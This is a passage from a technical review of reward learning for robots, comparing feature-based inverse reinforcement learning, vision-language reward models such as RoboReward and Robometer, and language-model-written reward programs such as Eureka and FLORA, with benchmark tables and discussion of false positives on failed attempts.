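The chosen option is 1 lower on the second feature in the original pair and 1 higher in the new pair. The two differences cancel, so these comparisons push the second weight towards zero. If the person had left out five features, the program could create 31 extra comparisons from one answer.

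This can also create false evidence, because someone who names only the main reason for a choice may still care about the others, and each swap then trains the reward function to ignore something that matters. Peng and colleagues found that their method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a method that asked only about whole options. In a study with real participants, the extra questions did not significantly increase participants' effort.

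*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends collecting short explanations along with choices, especially where the model's confidence in the features it extracts is lowest. Explanations given for one task can also help with others, because a reason such as "avoids collisions" can apply to several tasks. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang and colleagues report up to twice the policy performance of other methods on new tasks.

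### Turning an instruction into a mask

Demonstrations can come with explanations too. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The state in its task has 19 numbers, which describe the position and orientation of a robot's hand and the locations of a person, a laptop and a table. A language model, GPT-4o, uses the instruction to mark each number as relevant or irrelevant. For the laptop instruction, only the six coordinates of the hand and the laptop should count as relevant.

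The simplest way to use this mask is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. But if the language model wrongly excludes a relevant number, the reward can never use it. Masked IRL instead adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\big|$$

Here m_j is 1 if input j is relevant and 0 otherwise, and s^(j) is the state with noise added to input j. The program adds this penalty to the usual maximum-entropy loss, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can still override a wrong mask. When the language model supplied the masks, the penalty still helped, but setting inputs to zero worked poorly.

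When an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", a second language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. A detour around the table suggests that the person meant the table. The model's suggestions included the correct meaning 76.4% of the time. With this step, 71% of the inputs marked relevant were actually relevant, up from 53% without it and compared with 79% for clear instructions. The mask kept 88% of the relevant inputs, down slightly from 91%.

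In simulation, Masked IRL worked well with as few as five demonstrations for each preference. A method that gave the reward network the same instructions but no masks needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach similar accuracy. A program generated the demonstrations and wrote the instructions from the true features, so the instructions always named the right features, unlike a real user's.

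Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts who guided a real robot arm by hand. They tested the rewards trained in simulation on this data by picking the recorded path that each reward scored highest. With masks, these choices lost 44.8% less true reward than without them, and with perfect masks they lost 59.4% less.

### Choosing features from demonstrations alone

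A program can also look for features without further human input. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev and colleagues use the state variables, their squares and the product of each pair of variables as candidate features. A state with six numbers gives 27 candidates. A policy that matches the expert's average value for every candidate also matches the mean, variance and correlations of the expert's states.

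The method chooses among the candidate features using the maximum-entropy formula, in which a trajectory's log probability increases with its reward. A feature that affects the reward should therefore tend to correlate with the log probability. The method estimates each demonstration's probability from how common its states are across all the demonstrations, then ranks the candidates with an F-statistic, a standard measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. It keeps the highest-ranked features and fits their weights as usual.

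Agents trained on these rewards earned the following true returns, averaged over ten test runs:

| Task | Selected features | All candidates | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | −217 | −221 | −157 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 455 | 115 | 500 |
| Swinging up a two-link arm | −135 | −132 | −74 |

The pendulum was the only task where hand-picked features did about as well as automatically selected ones. But in two of the three tasks, automatic selection was not clearly better than keeping every candidate feature.

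In a follow-up, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, added products of three variables and tested the method on simulated walking and running robots. A state of 17 numbers has 1,139 such candidates, of which the method kept 12 for the running cheetah. These are the true returns, with the adversarial method AIRL for comparison:

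| Robot | Selected features | State variables only | AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,514 | 4,923 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 3,108 | 1,157 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
| Hopper | 2,110 | 1,222 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
| Ant | 2,236 | 1,681 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

The apparent improvement over the expert on Ant is much smaller than the variation between runs. AIRL's reward network had 609 weights, compared with 10 to 20 for the selected features, and AIRL might have done better with more demonstrations.

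People can read and edit such a small reward. For the cheetah, the largest term rewarded forward speed, as it should. Doubling that term raised the average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09, although speeds varied by more than this within each condition. Across 150 demonstrations, the learned reward correlated at 0.78 with the true reward.

### What automatic selection can miss

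The method selects features that vary with how typical a demonstration is, and these may not be the ones the expert cares about. If a robot's progress and its spin speed are equal in every demonstration, they have the same F-statistic, so neither ranking the features nor fitting the weights can separate them. An unusual starting position can make a demonstration look improbable even if the expert handled it well, so features linked to the start may rank too high.

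A feature that every expert handles perfectly has the opposite problem. If no driver in the demonstrations ever tailgates, tailgating can't correlate with anything because it never varies. The follow-up adds recordings from a poorly trained agent and labels them as improbable. The stated purpose of adding them was to reduce overfitting, but they should also help with this problem if the agent makes the relevant mistake.

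The cheetah's learned reward also contains terms that the true one lacks, such as a bonus for the product of two of the robot's angles. A person could delete such a term, but would first have to recognise it as a distractor. Baimukashev and colleagues tested the rewards only on the robots that had supplied the demonstrations, so the tests don't show whether these terms would cause problems on other robots.

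### The cost in human time

FERL needs far fewer demonstrations than the competing network, but slightly more recordings overall. For the three-feature reward, it uses three demonstrations and 30 traces, or 33 recordings, while the network uses 30 demonstrations. The traces are shorter, so FERL needs about 1,120 recorded states instead of 1,920. Reusing the features would save more. If another person wanted different weights on the same three features, a few more demonstrations might be enough, whereas a network trained from scratch might need another 30.

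Reuse matters even more for similarity questions. Collecting a thousand answers is too much work for one person and one task, but it makes sense if many people share the result. The study with real participants supports this, since a newcomer benefited from the other nine people's answers. Adding a sentence to each demonstration should take much less effort. At the ratio Masked IRL achieved in simulation, five demonstrations with masks would replace about 24 without them, if real instructions are as informative as the simulated ones.

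Automatic selection requires no extra answers, but the experiments on it used 100 to 200 demonstrations per task, all by trained agents. A person would find it tedious to provide that many, and their demonstrations would probably be less consistent. Neither these experiments nor FERL's used images as input. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest first compressing images into features with an autoencoder.

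The user studies of FERL and SIRL also don't show whether people would think of the right features on their own, because the researchers told participants which features to teach or consider.

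## Do pretrained vision-language models make image-based rewards reliable?

The Atari reward networks of Christiano and colleagues had to learn both what a ball looks like and how much reward to assign for hitting it from the same few thousand comparisons. A pretrained network has already learned general image features from a large collection of pictures, usually while being trained for another purpose such as labelling photographs. The reward data is then needed only to connect those features with success at a task.

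A vision-language model is trained on images or video together with text, so it can also take the task as a written instruction. One reward model could then serve many tasks, including some that nobody has demonstrated. Results from 2026 show that such rewards can train real robots, but they still often give high scores to failed attempts.

### Thirty-two features from eleven videos

An early version of the idea used no text. Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, built rewards on Inception, a network that had learned to label photographs. They had about a dozen phone videos for each of two tasks, opening a door and pouring a drink. A single layer of Inception turns one image into 35 × 35 × 256 = 313,600 numbers, far too many to weigh with 11 pouring videos, so they selected a few:

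1. A program splits each video into a chosen number of steps, so that the frames within a step have similar features.
2. It scores every feature by how well it separates the frames of one step from all the others.
3. It keeps the 32 highest-scoring features for each step. The reward for the step is highest when these features are close to their average in the demonstrations.
4. It adds up the rewards for the steps, and each step can earn twice as much as the one before.

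The score in step 2 is

$$z = 5\,|\mu^+ - \mu^-| - (\sigma^+ + \sigma^-)$$

where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the frames of the step, and μ⁻ and σ⁻ are the same for the other frames. A feature that averages 2 during the step and 0 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both, scores 9. A feature whose averages differ by only 0.2, with standard deviations of 1, scores −1.

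Sermanet and colleagues derived this from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning by making two drastic assumptions, that any sequence of images is physically possible and that all features are independent. Fitting then needs only a mean and a spread for each feature, which leaves little room for overfitting.

With the door reward, a real robot arm learned to open the door consistently over 11 rounds of ten attempts each, starting from a demonstration that worked about 10% of the time. It learned about as fast as with a reward from a motion sensor on the door handle, even when the videos showed only human hands. The images affected only the reward, since the policy used joint angles and speeds.

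The rewards were less dependable on other test videos. One stayed flat while someone poured a nearly transparent liquid into a glass, and the reward for gripping the door handle was noisy. With three steps per task, the overlap between the frames selected by each step's reward and those marked by people was 53% for the door task and 40% for pouring, compared with about 25% for random answers.

### From similarity to progress

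Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) used a pretrained model as the reward without any demonstrations. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey from July, describe the principle. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, converts the camera image into one list of numbers, u, and the written goal into another, v. The reward is their similarity, usually the cosine of the angle between them:

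$$r = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

This reward is zero-shot, meaning it needs no training on the task. But CLIP was trained to recognize what a picture shows, not how far a task has advanced, so a picture of a gripper at a closed drawer could match "open the drawer" almost as well as a picture of the drawer open. Zhang and colleagues note that such scores often need rescaling or a threshold before they can serve as rewards.

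LIV, also from 2023, likewise takes one image and a written goal and outputs a similarity score. Its developers trained the representation on videos of tasks, aiming for the score to rise as the scene approached the goal. But a single image still doesn't show what happened earlier. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a robot has to put away several objects, picking up the first can look nearly identical to picking up the second.

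ReWiND (2025) takes the instruction and a sequence of frames, and outputs a progress score for every frame. Its network is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it learns from successful robot demonstrations. *Position* gives the training penalty as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\left(r_t - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \left(r_t^-\right)^2\right]$$

where r_t is the predicted progress at frame t of a demonstration with T frames. The target is the share of the video that has elapsed, so it is 0.75 at frame 6 of 8. The second term pushes the scores r_t⁻, which the model gives to videos paired with the wrong instruction, towards zero. ReWiND also plays parts of successful videos backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and the target progress then falls from frame to frame.

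### Grading a whole episode

*RoboReward* (January 2026) scores only the end result. It takes the instruction and the full video of an attempt, and gives a grade from 1, for no progress, to 5, for meeting every requirement. A 4 means a single minor requirement is missing. The researchers fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model. They left its image-processing layers unchanged, so the visual features came entirely from pretraining.

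Most of their 45,072 training examples came from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Nearly all of these demonstrations succeed, so the researchers made failures by cutting videos short or by pairing them with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and no progress if it is to clean the pot. Another model then checked the grades given to these examples. Real failures came from RoboArena, a project in which people run robot policies and score each attempt.

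The benchmark has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, with task descriptions that don't appear in the training data. People checked every grade. The error is the average distance between the predicted grade and the correct one:

| Model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
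| Qwen3-VL 8B, before reward training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Pretrained models without reward training are within about one grade on average, and reward training reduces their error by roughly a quarter. But the remaining error of 0.665 is still large on a five-point scale. If every wrong grade were off by exactly one, the best model would misgrade about two-thirds of episodes. The general-purpose models in the comparison date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

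### Adding real failures

A failed attempt has no obvious progress percentage. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and lifts it again, elapsed time doesn't show how far it got. Judging that a successful attempt was better is much easier, so *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on both progress labels and comparisons between attempts.

Robometer takes an instruction and eight frames of a video, and outputs progress and a probability of success for each frame. During training it also takes a second video and predicts which of the two shows the task done better. Each pair contrasts a success with a failure, a video of the right task with one of another task, or a normal video with a partly reversed one. Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length to tell which is better. The training data contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Training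 uses failures without progress labels only in these comparisons.

Liang and colleagues' network processes both videos together before choosing one, whereas the Bradley-Terry method scores each video separately. Only the progress output serves as the reward, so the comparisons improve it indirectly, through the layers that the outputs share. When trained with the Bradley-Terry method instead, the model ranked attempts about half as well on the measure described below.

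Three institutions recorded several hundred new videos for the test, with robots, scenes and camera angles chosen to differ from the training data. Some showed failures, some clumsy attempts and some successes.

### Scores that follow the clock

Developers often test a progress model by measuring how consistently its scores rise over time in successful videos, a measure called value-order correlation. *Position* criticises this measure because it does not capture how the robot carries out the task. A model could do well by learning what robots usually look like early and late in a video. Such a model would also give rising scores to a failed attempt in which the robot looks as it usually does at each stage.

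Liang and colleagues' experiments show how much the two abilities can differ. The first column below is the correlation with time in successful videos. The second is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of attempts at the same task ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. A tau of 0 is chance, and 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order if there are no ties.

| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts |
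|---|---|---|
| Robometer, progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer with comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer with comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Enlarged ReWiND network, same data as Robometer | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Adding comparisons and failures doubled the ranking score but left the correlation with time almost unchanged. A test on successful videos alone would have shown no benefit from either. The ranking test is slightly unfair to RoboReward, because its five grades produce more ties, and each tie lowers tau.

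The last row suggests that pretraining matters a lot, since the ReWiND network lacks Robometer's vision-language model and ranks attempts no better than chance. It is also an eighth of Robometer's size, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. Pretraining on general images and text isn't enough, however. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on another set of robot successes and failures, its scores correlated with time at 0.73, but its ranking score was only 0.10. Robometer's ranking score was 0.44 without training on that set and 0.80 after it.

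In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) based their progress labels entirely on elapsed time. They took recordings from 24 datasets, selected 11 evenly spaced frames from each, and labelled the frames 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B to predict the label from one frame and the instruction, sometimes with the first frame for reference. Fine-tuning lowered the average error from 0.378 to 0.302. If the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 labels, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.27, so even the fine-tuned model was poor at predicting elapsed time.

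It was better at judging simulated robots. On attempts by a policy that had not yet trained on the reward, its scores ranked 80% of pairs in the order implied by the simulator's own signals. Elapsed time is a noisy label for progress, so a model can learn something useful from it without reproducing it closely.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the label is noisy because real progress can jump when the robot completes a major step and stay level while it searches or aligns a part. They recommend testing on failures, reversals and pauses, where progress doesn't match elapsed time.

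### High scores for near misses

*Position* tested three reward models on RoboArena videos that people had scored: ReWiND, the fine-tuned model Robo-Dopamine, and GVL, which uses a general model (here GPT-5) to judge the frames. For picking up and placing objects, they ordered 72 to 77% of pairs of videos the same way people did. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and was close to chance for tool use.

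The models tended to score failures too highly. In a separate recording, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. When another robot spilled nuts beside the plate, the scores from ReWiND and GVL kept rising. *Position* attributes this to the training data, because researchers usually discard recordings of failures, and a model trained on hardly any is unlikely to learn to penalise them.

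One way to address this is to train on artificial failures. When *RoboReward* trained the 4B model without them, its benchmark error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Leaving out only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. But most of the benchmark also comes from demonstrations altered in the same ways, so it favours a model trained on such alterations. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, the error was 0.806 with artificial failures in the training data and 0.797 without them. The artificial failures helped the model cover more robots and instructions, but there is no sign that they made it better at recognising real failures on a robot it had already trained on.

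*Position* instead showed GVL videos of real failed robot attempts at the task before asking it for a score. This improved GVL's agreement with people and reduced harmful false positives. The method requires no retraining, but someone first has to record the failures.

Training on real failures also helped Robometer. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a robot carried a marker to a pen holder and dropped it. Robometer's score fell sharply, while RoboReward's stayed high. In a failure-detection test on 100 new videos, Robometer had an average F1 score (which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms) of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward 4B. Robometer scored only 0.58 on towel folding, the same as a simple method based on the robot policy's uncertainty.

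Robometer was trained on a million recordings, but in the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues it gave almost the same score for opening the wrong drawer as for opening the right one. Its training includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, but most of these mismatches are probably more obvious than the difference between two drawers in one cabinet.

### Where the camera stands

Moving the camera changes the image but should not change the reward. Zhang and colleagues list viewpoint among the main things a progress model should be robust to, and warn that rewards based on a picture of the goal are especially sensitive to it. Viewpoint can also cause problems when the goal is written. For one of their datasets, Liang and colleagues selected camera views in which words such as "left" and "right" matched the picture. From the opposite side of the table, the "left bowl" in "put the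 cup in the left bowl" would appear on the right of the image. They also dropped a set of wrist-camera recordings because the object was often out of view.

*RoboReward* found that models' errors varied widely across the datasets in its benchmark. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one dataset and 1.37 on another. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, had an error of 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot. The datasets differ in robot, task, scene and camera position, so these results don't show how much of the variation comes from the viewpoint. Scoring the same attempts from several cameras would isolate the viewpoint's effect.

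Some relevant information isn't visible from any camera angle. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can't measure contact forces or grip firmness, so it may miss a failure until something visibly slips. This is another case of the missing-feature problem, and more image data would help only where the force has a visible effect.

### Robots trained on these rewards

Two of the papers used their rewards for reinforcement learning on real robot arms. In both, the arm started with a policy that already worked occasionally. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

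| Task | Tested by | Before | RoboReward | Robometer | Human-given reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | *RoboReward* | 5% | 50% | – | 75% |
| Open a drawer | *RoboReward* | 10% | 80% | – | 90% |
| One-stage task | Liang and colleagues | 20% | 55% | 85% | – |
| Two-stage task | Liang and colleagues | 20% | 20% | 70% | – |

The human reward was 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. RoboReward came close to it on the drawer but not on the monkey, although the gap between 50% and 75% is only five successes in 20 trials. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the reward, the success rates on the same two tasks were 10% and 45%. *RoboReward* used its 8B model, while Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the 4B version, which had done better in their ranking test. They did not test a human-given reward, so it is unclear how much room for improvement Robometer left.

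RoboReward trailed because it often gave the highest grade when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The reward model also determined when an attempt was finished, so these false positives both rewarded the mistake and ended the attempt early.

Wu and colleagues used their progress scores more cautiously on real robots. They recorded 60 attempts per task, scored them afterwards, and trained the policy to imitate the best ones. Success over 60 trials rose on all four tasks, for example from 47% to 62% for opening a drawer and from 8% to 88% for pulling a tissue from a box. When the scores came from Qwen3-VL before its reward training, success on the tissue task reached 95%, but success on the drawer task fell from 47% to 18%, which shows that an unreliable reward can damage a policy that was working moderately well.

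Their simulated test compared several rewards with the simulator's own. The policy began at 55.6% success. Training raised this to 60.7% with the simulator's reward, 58.9% with Wu and colleagues' progress scores and 57.4% with Robometer, but lowered it to 53.4% with RoboReward 8B. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, and repeated evaluations of one policy typically varied by about two points, so the order of the closest results is uncertain.

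RoboReward did poorly despite having the lowest error of 22 models on its own benchmark. The *RoboReward* paper had also reported a correlation of 0.83, in earlier simulations, between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it. Both the benchmark and those simulations used one grade at the end of each attempt. Wu and colleagues instead asked for a new score every ten steps, when most attempts were unfinished, although RoboReward's training had been designed for grading the final state.

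## What is gained by extracting features from images first?

A reward model that takes whole images receives information about lighting, colours and camera angle as well as the task. Alternatively, a vision model can first convert each image into a few quantities, such as the positions of a gripper and a drawer handle, and a short program can compute the reward from those. For opening a drawer, the program might add the gripper's distance from the handle and the distance the drawer still has to travel, then negate the total. Repainting the drawer would not change this reward, as long as the vision model still found the handle.

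### Reward programs written by language models

Language models can now write the program that computes the reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the source code of a simulated environment, and asked it for a reward function in Python. The search trains a policy on each of 16 candidate programs and scores the policies with a separate measure of success. GPT-4 then receives the best program, with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Each search has five rounds, with up to 80 policies trained in total, and the team ran five searches per task.

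On 83% of 29 simulated tasks, the resulting rewards trained better policies than rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks. The search also improved poor human-written rewards. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them.

People can also read these programs and find mistakes. One example in the paper rewards a robot hand for turning an object to a target angle, and subtracts a penalty if the object spins faster than 0.5. The penalty is proportional to e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and almost zero at 2.5. Spinning far above the limit is therefore penalized less than spinning just above it, presumably the opposite of what GPT-4 was meant to write. The same mistake would be much harder to find in the weights of an image network.

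*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a compact description of the environment as Python classes instead of its source code. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, the generated rewards worked about as well as expert-written ones or better. People could then watch the trained robot and ask for changes in plain language. For example, a four-legged robot that was told to lie down did so upside down, and one sentence of feedback was enough to correct the reward.

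Both methods need the exact state of the simulator. Xie and colleagues wrote that their reward code "does not need to handle perception", because the positions of objects are already variables. They ran two of their policies on a real arm, using an image-segmentation model and a depth camera to estimate the positions of the cubes. But those estimates went to the policy, which had finished training in simulation, so the reward code never had to use camera data.

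Later work often keeps this arrangement. In *OCALM* (2024), a language model writes reward programs for Atari games from lists of the objects on the screen. The lists come from a software framework, although the researchers note that a learned detector could supply them. The prompt in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) still includes the 3D position of each object. Zhang and colleagues write in their survey that reward programs shift much of the difficulty to choosing features and getting reliable access to the state.

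### Boxes and points from video

Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, tested the effect of changing only the input, from images to objects. Their videos showed people reaching, pushing a block, and putting a peg in a box. A detector drew bounding boxes around the hand and the objects, and a network received only the corners of these bounding boxes and the distances between their centres. The network learned to match corresponding moments in different videos of the same task. The closer the network's encoding of the current scene was to its encoding of the finished task, the higher the reward.

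An older method, XIRL, learns from the images themselves with the same kind of training. Kumar and colleagues used each reward to train policies in simulation, then ran them on a real arm for 15 trials per task. Policies trained with the box-based reward succeeded in 60% of pushing trials, compared with 27% for XIRL. The success rates were 86% and 26% for reaching, and 53% and 6% for the peg task. A hand-written reward did slightly better than the box-based reward on two of the tasks and worse on pushing.

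Both rewards are neural networks, so this comparison is fairly direct evidence that the input made the difference, although the two networks have different designs. The task was also hard for the image-based reward, because both rewards were learned from videos of people and had to score a simulated robot. Where the demonstrations and the test environment looked alike, the box-based reward did only as well as the image-based one. During policy training, the boxes came from the simulator's exact positions, so detector errors could not affect the reward.

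Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards*, computed the reward from real camera images throughout. They filmed a person doing a task once, tracked points on the object, and averaged how far the points had moved by each frame. The robot's reward is minus the difference between this average and the one from its own attempt. If the person had pushed a sheet of paper 100 pixels to the right by a given frame and the robot had pushed it 60, the reward would be −40.

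For sliding paper, a reward that compared whole images worked about as well as the point-based one. The paper fills much of the picture, so it matters little that a robot hand looks different from a human one. For opening a small music box, which needed a closer camera, the image-based reward failed, while the point-based one led to six successes in ten attempts. Matching the points individually still gave inconsistent rewards, because point 12 might be on the lid in one video and on the side in the other. Averaging the points' movement avoided this problem.

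That formula was written by hand. *GenFlowRL* (2025) also compares the motion of tracked points, 128 per object, but takes the target motion from a generative model instead of a human video.

### Learning the program from five demonstrations

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, combined tracked points with programs written by a language model. Their method, FLORA, builds a reward in these steps:

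1. A person or a detector marks the relevant regions, such as the gripper, the object and the target, in one reference image. This takes about a minute and happens once per type of task.
2. At the start of each episode, a pretrained vision model finds the same regions in the first frame.
3. A tracker follows points in each region in three dimensions. The program expresses their coordinates relative to the objects, so moving the whole scene 10 cm to the left changes nothing.
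4. GPT-4.1 divides the task into stages and labels every frame of the five demonstrations with its stage.
5. A language model proposes programs that convert the tracked points into a progress score and a stage.
6. An optimiser adjusts the numbers in each program, such as distance thresholds, using three of the demonstrations.
7. The language model receives the best programs, with their scores on all five demonstrations, and revises them. Steps 5 to 7 then repeat.

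A program scores well in step 7 if its stages agree with the labels, its progress rises over time, and the reward it produces is rarely negative. The search takes one to eight hours per task and, unlike Eureka's, requires no trials by the robot.

FLORA uses the progress score as the potential in potential-based shaping, and adds the shaping term to a separate reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment would then earn about as much as one that never touched it, because the gains and losses in potential cancel. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second potential that depends on the highest progress reached so far, which a drop can't reduce.

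They prove that these additions leave the best policy unchanged, and claim that this rules out reward hacking. The proof applies only to runs without a time limit. Suppose the milestones reached are worth 3 points and γ is 0.99. Each later step then subtracts 1% of that, or 0.03, until the bonus is gone. If a time limit ends the episode first, part of the bonus can remain. Shaping also can't correct errors in the success signal. If a half-open box triggers that signal, the best policy under the shaped reward may still leave the box half open.

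### How well it ranked attempts

Xu and colleagues tested FLORA on eight tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task, they recorded ten successful attempts, ten spoiled by noise and ten with random actions. They ranked these 30 attempts by each reward model and by the simulator's own reward, then measured how well the two rankings agreed with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The image-based models in the table are ReWiND, trained further on the same demonstrations, and a fine-tuned LIV.

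| Test conditions | FLORA | ReWiND | LIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of scene as the demonstrations | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Object and gripper moved by 40 cm | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Camera turned by 30° | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Objects changed in colour and size | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

FLORA scored highest in every row, but its scores also fell under every change. It lost more than ReWiND did when the objects moved (0.23 against 0.13) and when they changed colour and size (0.27 against 0.08). The second drop is surprising because FLORA's reward receives no colours. A distance threshold fitted to one size of object may be wrong for another, or the vision model may have found the wrong regions. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. FLORA still separated the rewards for successes and failures more widely than ReWiND did. With changed objects, the average gap was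 0.32 for FLORA and 0.04 for ReWiND.

The reference ranking may favour FLORA somewhat. Meta-World's own reward is a hand-written formula, so a program that computes distances between objects could match it partly because the two have a similar form.

Success rates avoid this problem. In simulation, policies trained with FLORA succeeded in 96% of attempts on the four simpler tasks and 42% on the four harder ones, where the best alternative reached about half that. On a real arm, policies trained with FLORA for 20 minutes succeeded in all 20 attempts at opening a box and all 20 at inserting a peg. Those trained with ReWiND succeeded in 8 and 5 at that point but reached 20 on both tasks after 40 minutes, so FLORA's advantage there was speed. Unscrewing a light bulb was harder, and after an hour FLORA had 9 successes and ReWiND had none.

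The team then reused the box-opening rewards in changed scenes without retraining them, and trained a new policy on each for 30 minutes. These are the successes out of 20:

| Change to the scene | FLORA | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 cm in each direction | 20 | 10 |
| Box moved by 10 cm in each direction | 19 | 0 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45° | 15 | 2 |
| First new box | 18 | 0 |
| Second new box | 17 | 0 |

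With the success signal alone, the robot never opened the box in these tests. The differences are far too large to be luck in the 20 attempts, but they all concern one task, and FLORA's developers ran the comparison. They didn't include RoboReward or Robometer, which have much more training data and have learned from failures. Xu and colleagues point out that such models need large-scale pretraining and then fine-tuning for each task, which can take eight hours, but FLORA's search can take as long.

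### The features or the program?

FLORA differs from ReWiND in both its input and its type of function. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a transformer, trained on the same tracked points with the same objective. Here are its results next to the other two:

| Reward model | Correlation with time in successful attempts | Ranking of attempts | Ranking after objects moved |
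|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND, from images | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Transformer, from tracked points | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FLORA's program, from tracked points | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The transformer followed the progress of successful attempts almost perfectly, but it ranked a mix of successful and failed attempts much worse than the program did. All five demonstrations were successes, so a flexible network could fit them by learning how the points usually move over time, without learning what a failure looks like. The image-based models in the previous section had the same problem with elapsed time, and using tracked points evidently doesn't solve it.

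In familiar scenes, most of FLORA's advantage over ReWiND comes from the program. Changing the input from images to points raises the ranking score by 0.07, and replacing the transformer with a program raises it by another 0.20. After the objects moved, the points add 0.12 and the program adds 0.05. Xu and colleagues call the program the decisive factor in preventing memorisation, but the input seems to have mattered more once the scene changed. This split is rough because ReWiND also differs from the point-based transformer in its training data and objective.

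Replacing the transformer with a program also brings in knowledge from the language model. A language model trained on text about levers and lids can write a program that rewards the right distances before it receives any task data, whereas the transformer learns only from the five demonstrations and their stage labels. The experiment therefore can't show whether a program would beat a network that had the same knowledge.

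Other parts of FLORA mattered less consistently. Without the object-centred coordinates, the ranking score after objects moved fell from 0.57 to 0.47. Tracking points in two dimensions instead of three lowered the score in familiar scenes from 0.80 to 0.68, but slightly raised the score after objects moved, to 0.59. With stage labels from people instead of GPT-4.1, whose labels were 84.7% accurate, the score after objects moved rose from 0.57 to 0.68, a bigger gain than from doubling the number of demonstrations.

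The variety of the demonstrations was more important than their number. On a lever-pulling task, Xu and colleagues took all five demonstrations from an eighth of the usual range of positions. The ranking score stayed at 0.89 in familiar scenes but was 0.17 after objects moved, compared with 0.92 for demonstrations from the full range. Object-centred coordinates did not prevent this drop. When all five demonstrations were clumsy, the score after objects moved was 0.13, even though the correlation with time was 1.00. When two of the five were clean, the score was 0.93.

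### What the tracked points leave out

A reward program that uses tracked points depends on the tracker. FLORA's reward can degrade if a hand or another object blocks the camera's view. The gripper and objects stayed visible in all the simulated tests. Image-based rewards have this weakness too. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts rewards directly from images, uses several cameras, including one on the gripper, and estimates how confident each prediction is. Low confidence could indicate that something is blocking the view.

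The program also receives no information about unmarked objects, which can help. If the marked region is the handle of the middle drawer, opening the upper drawer should earn no progress, whereas Robometer gave almost the same score for opening either drawer. But in the recording where a lid hit a bowl on its way to the table, a program that tracked only the gripper, the lid and the table would miss the collision unless the collision disturbed one of those three. An image does contain the bowl, although the three reward models tested on that recording failed to penalise the collision.

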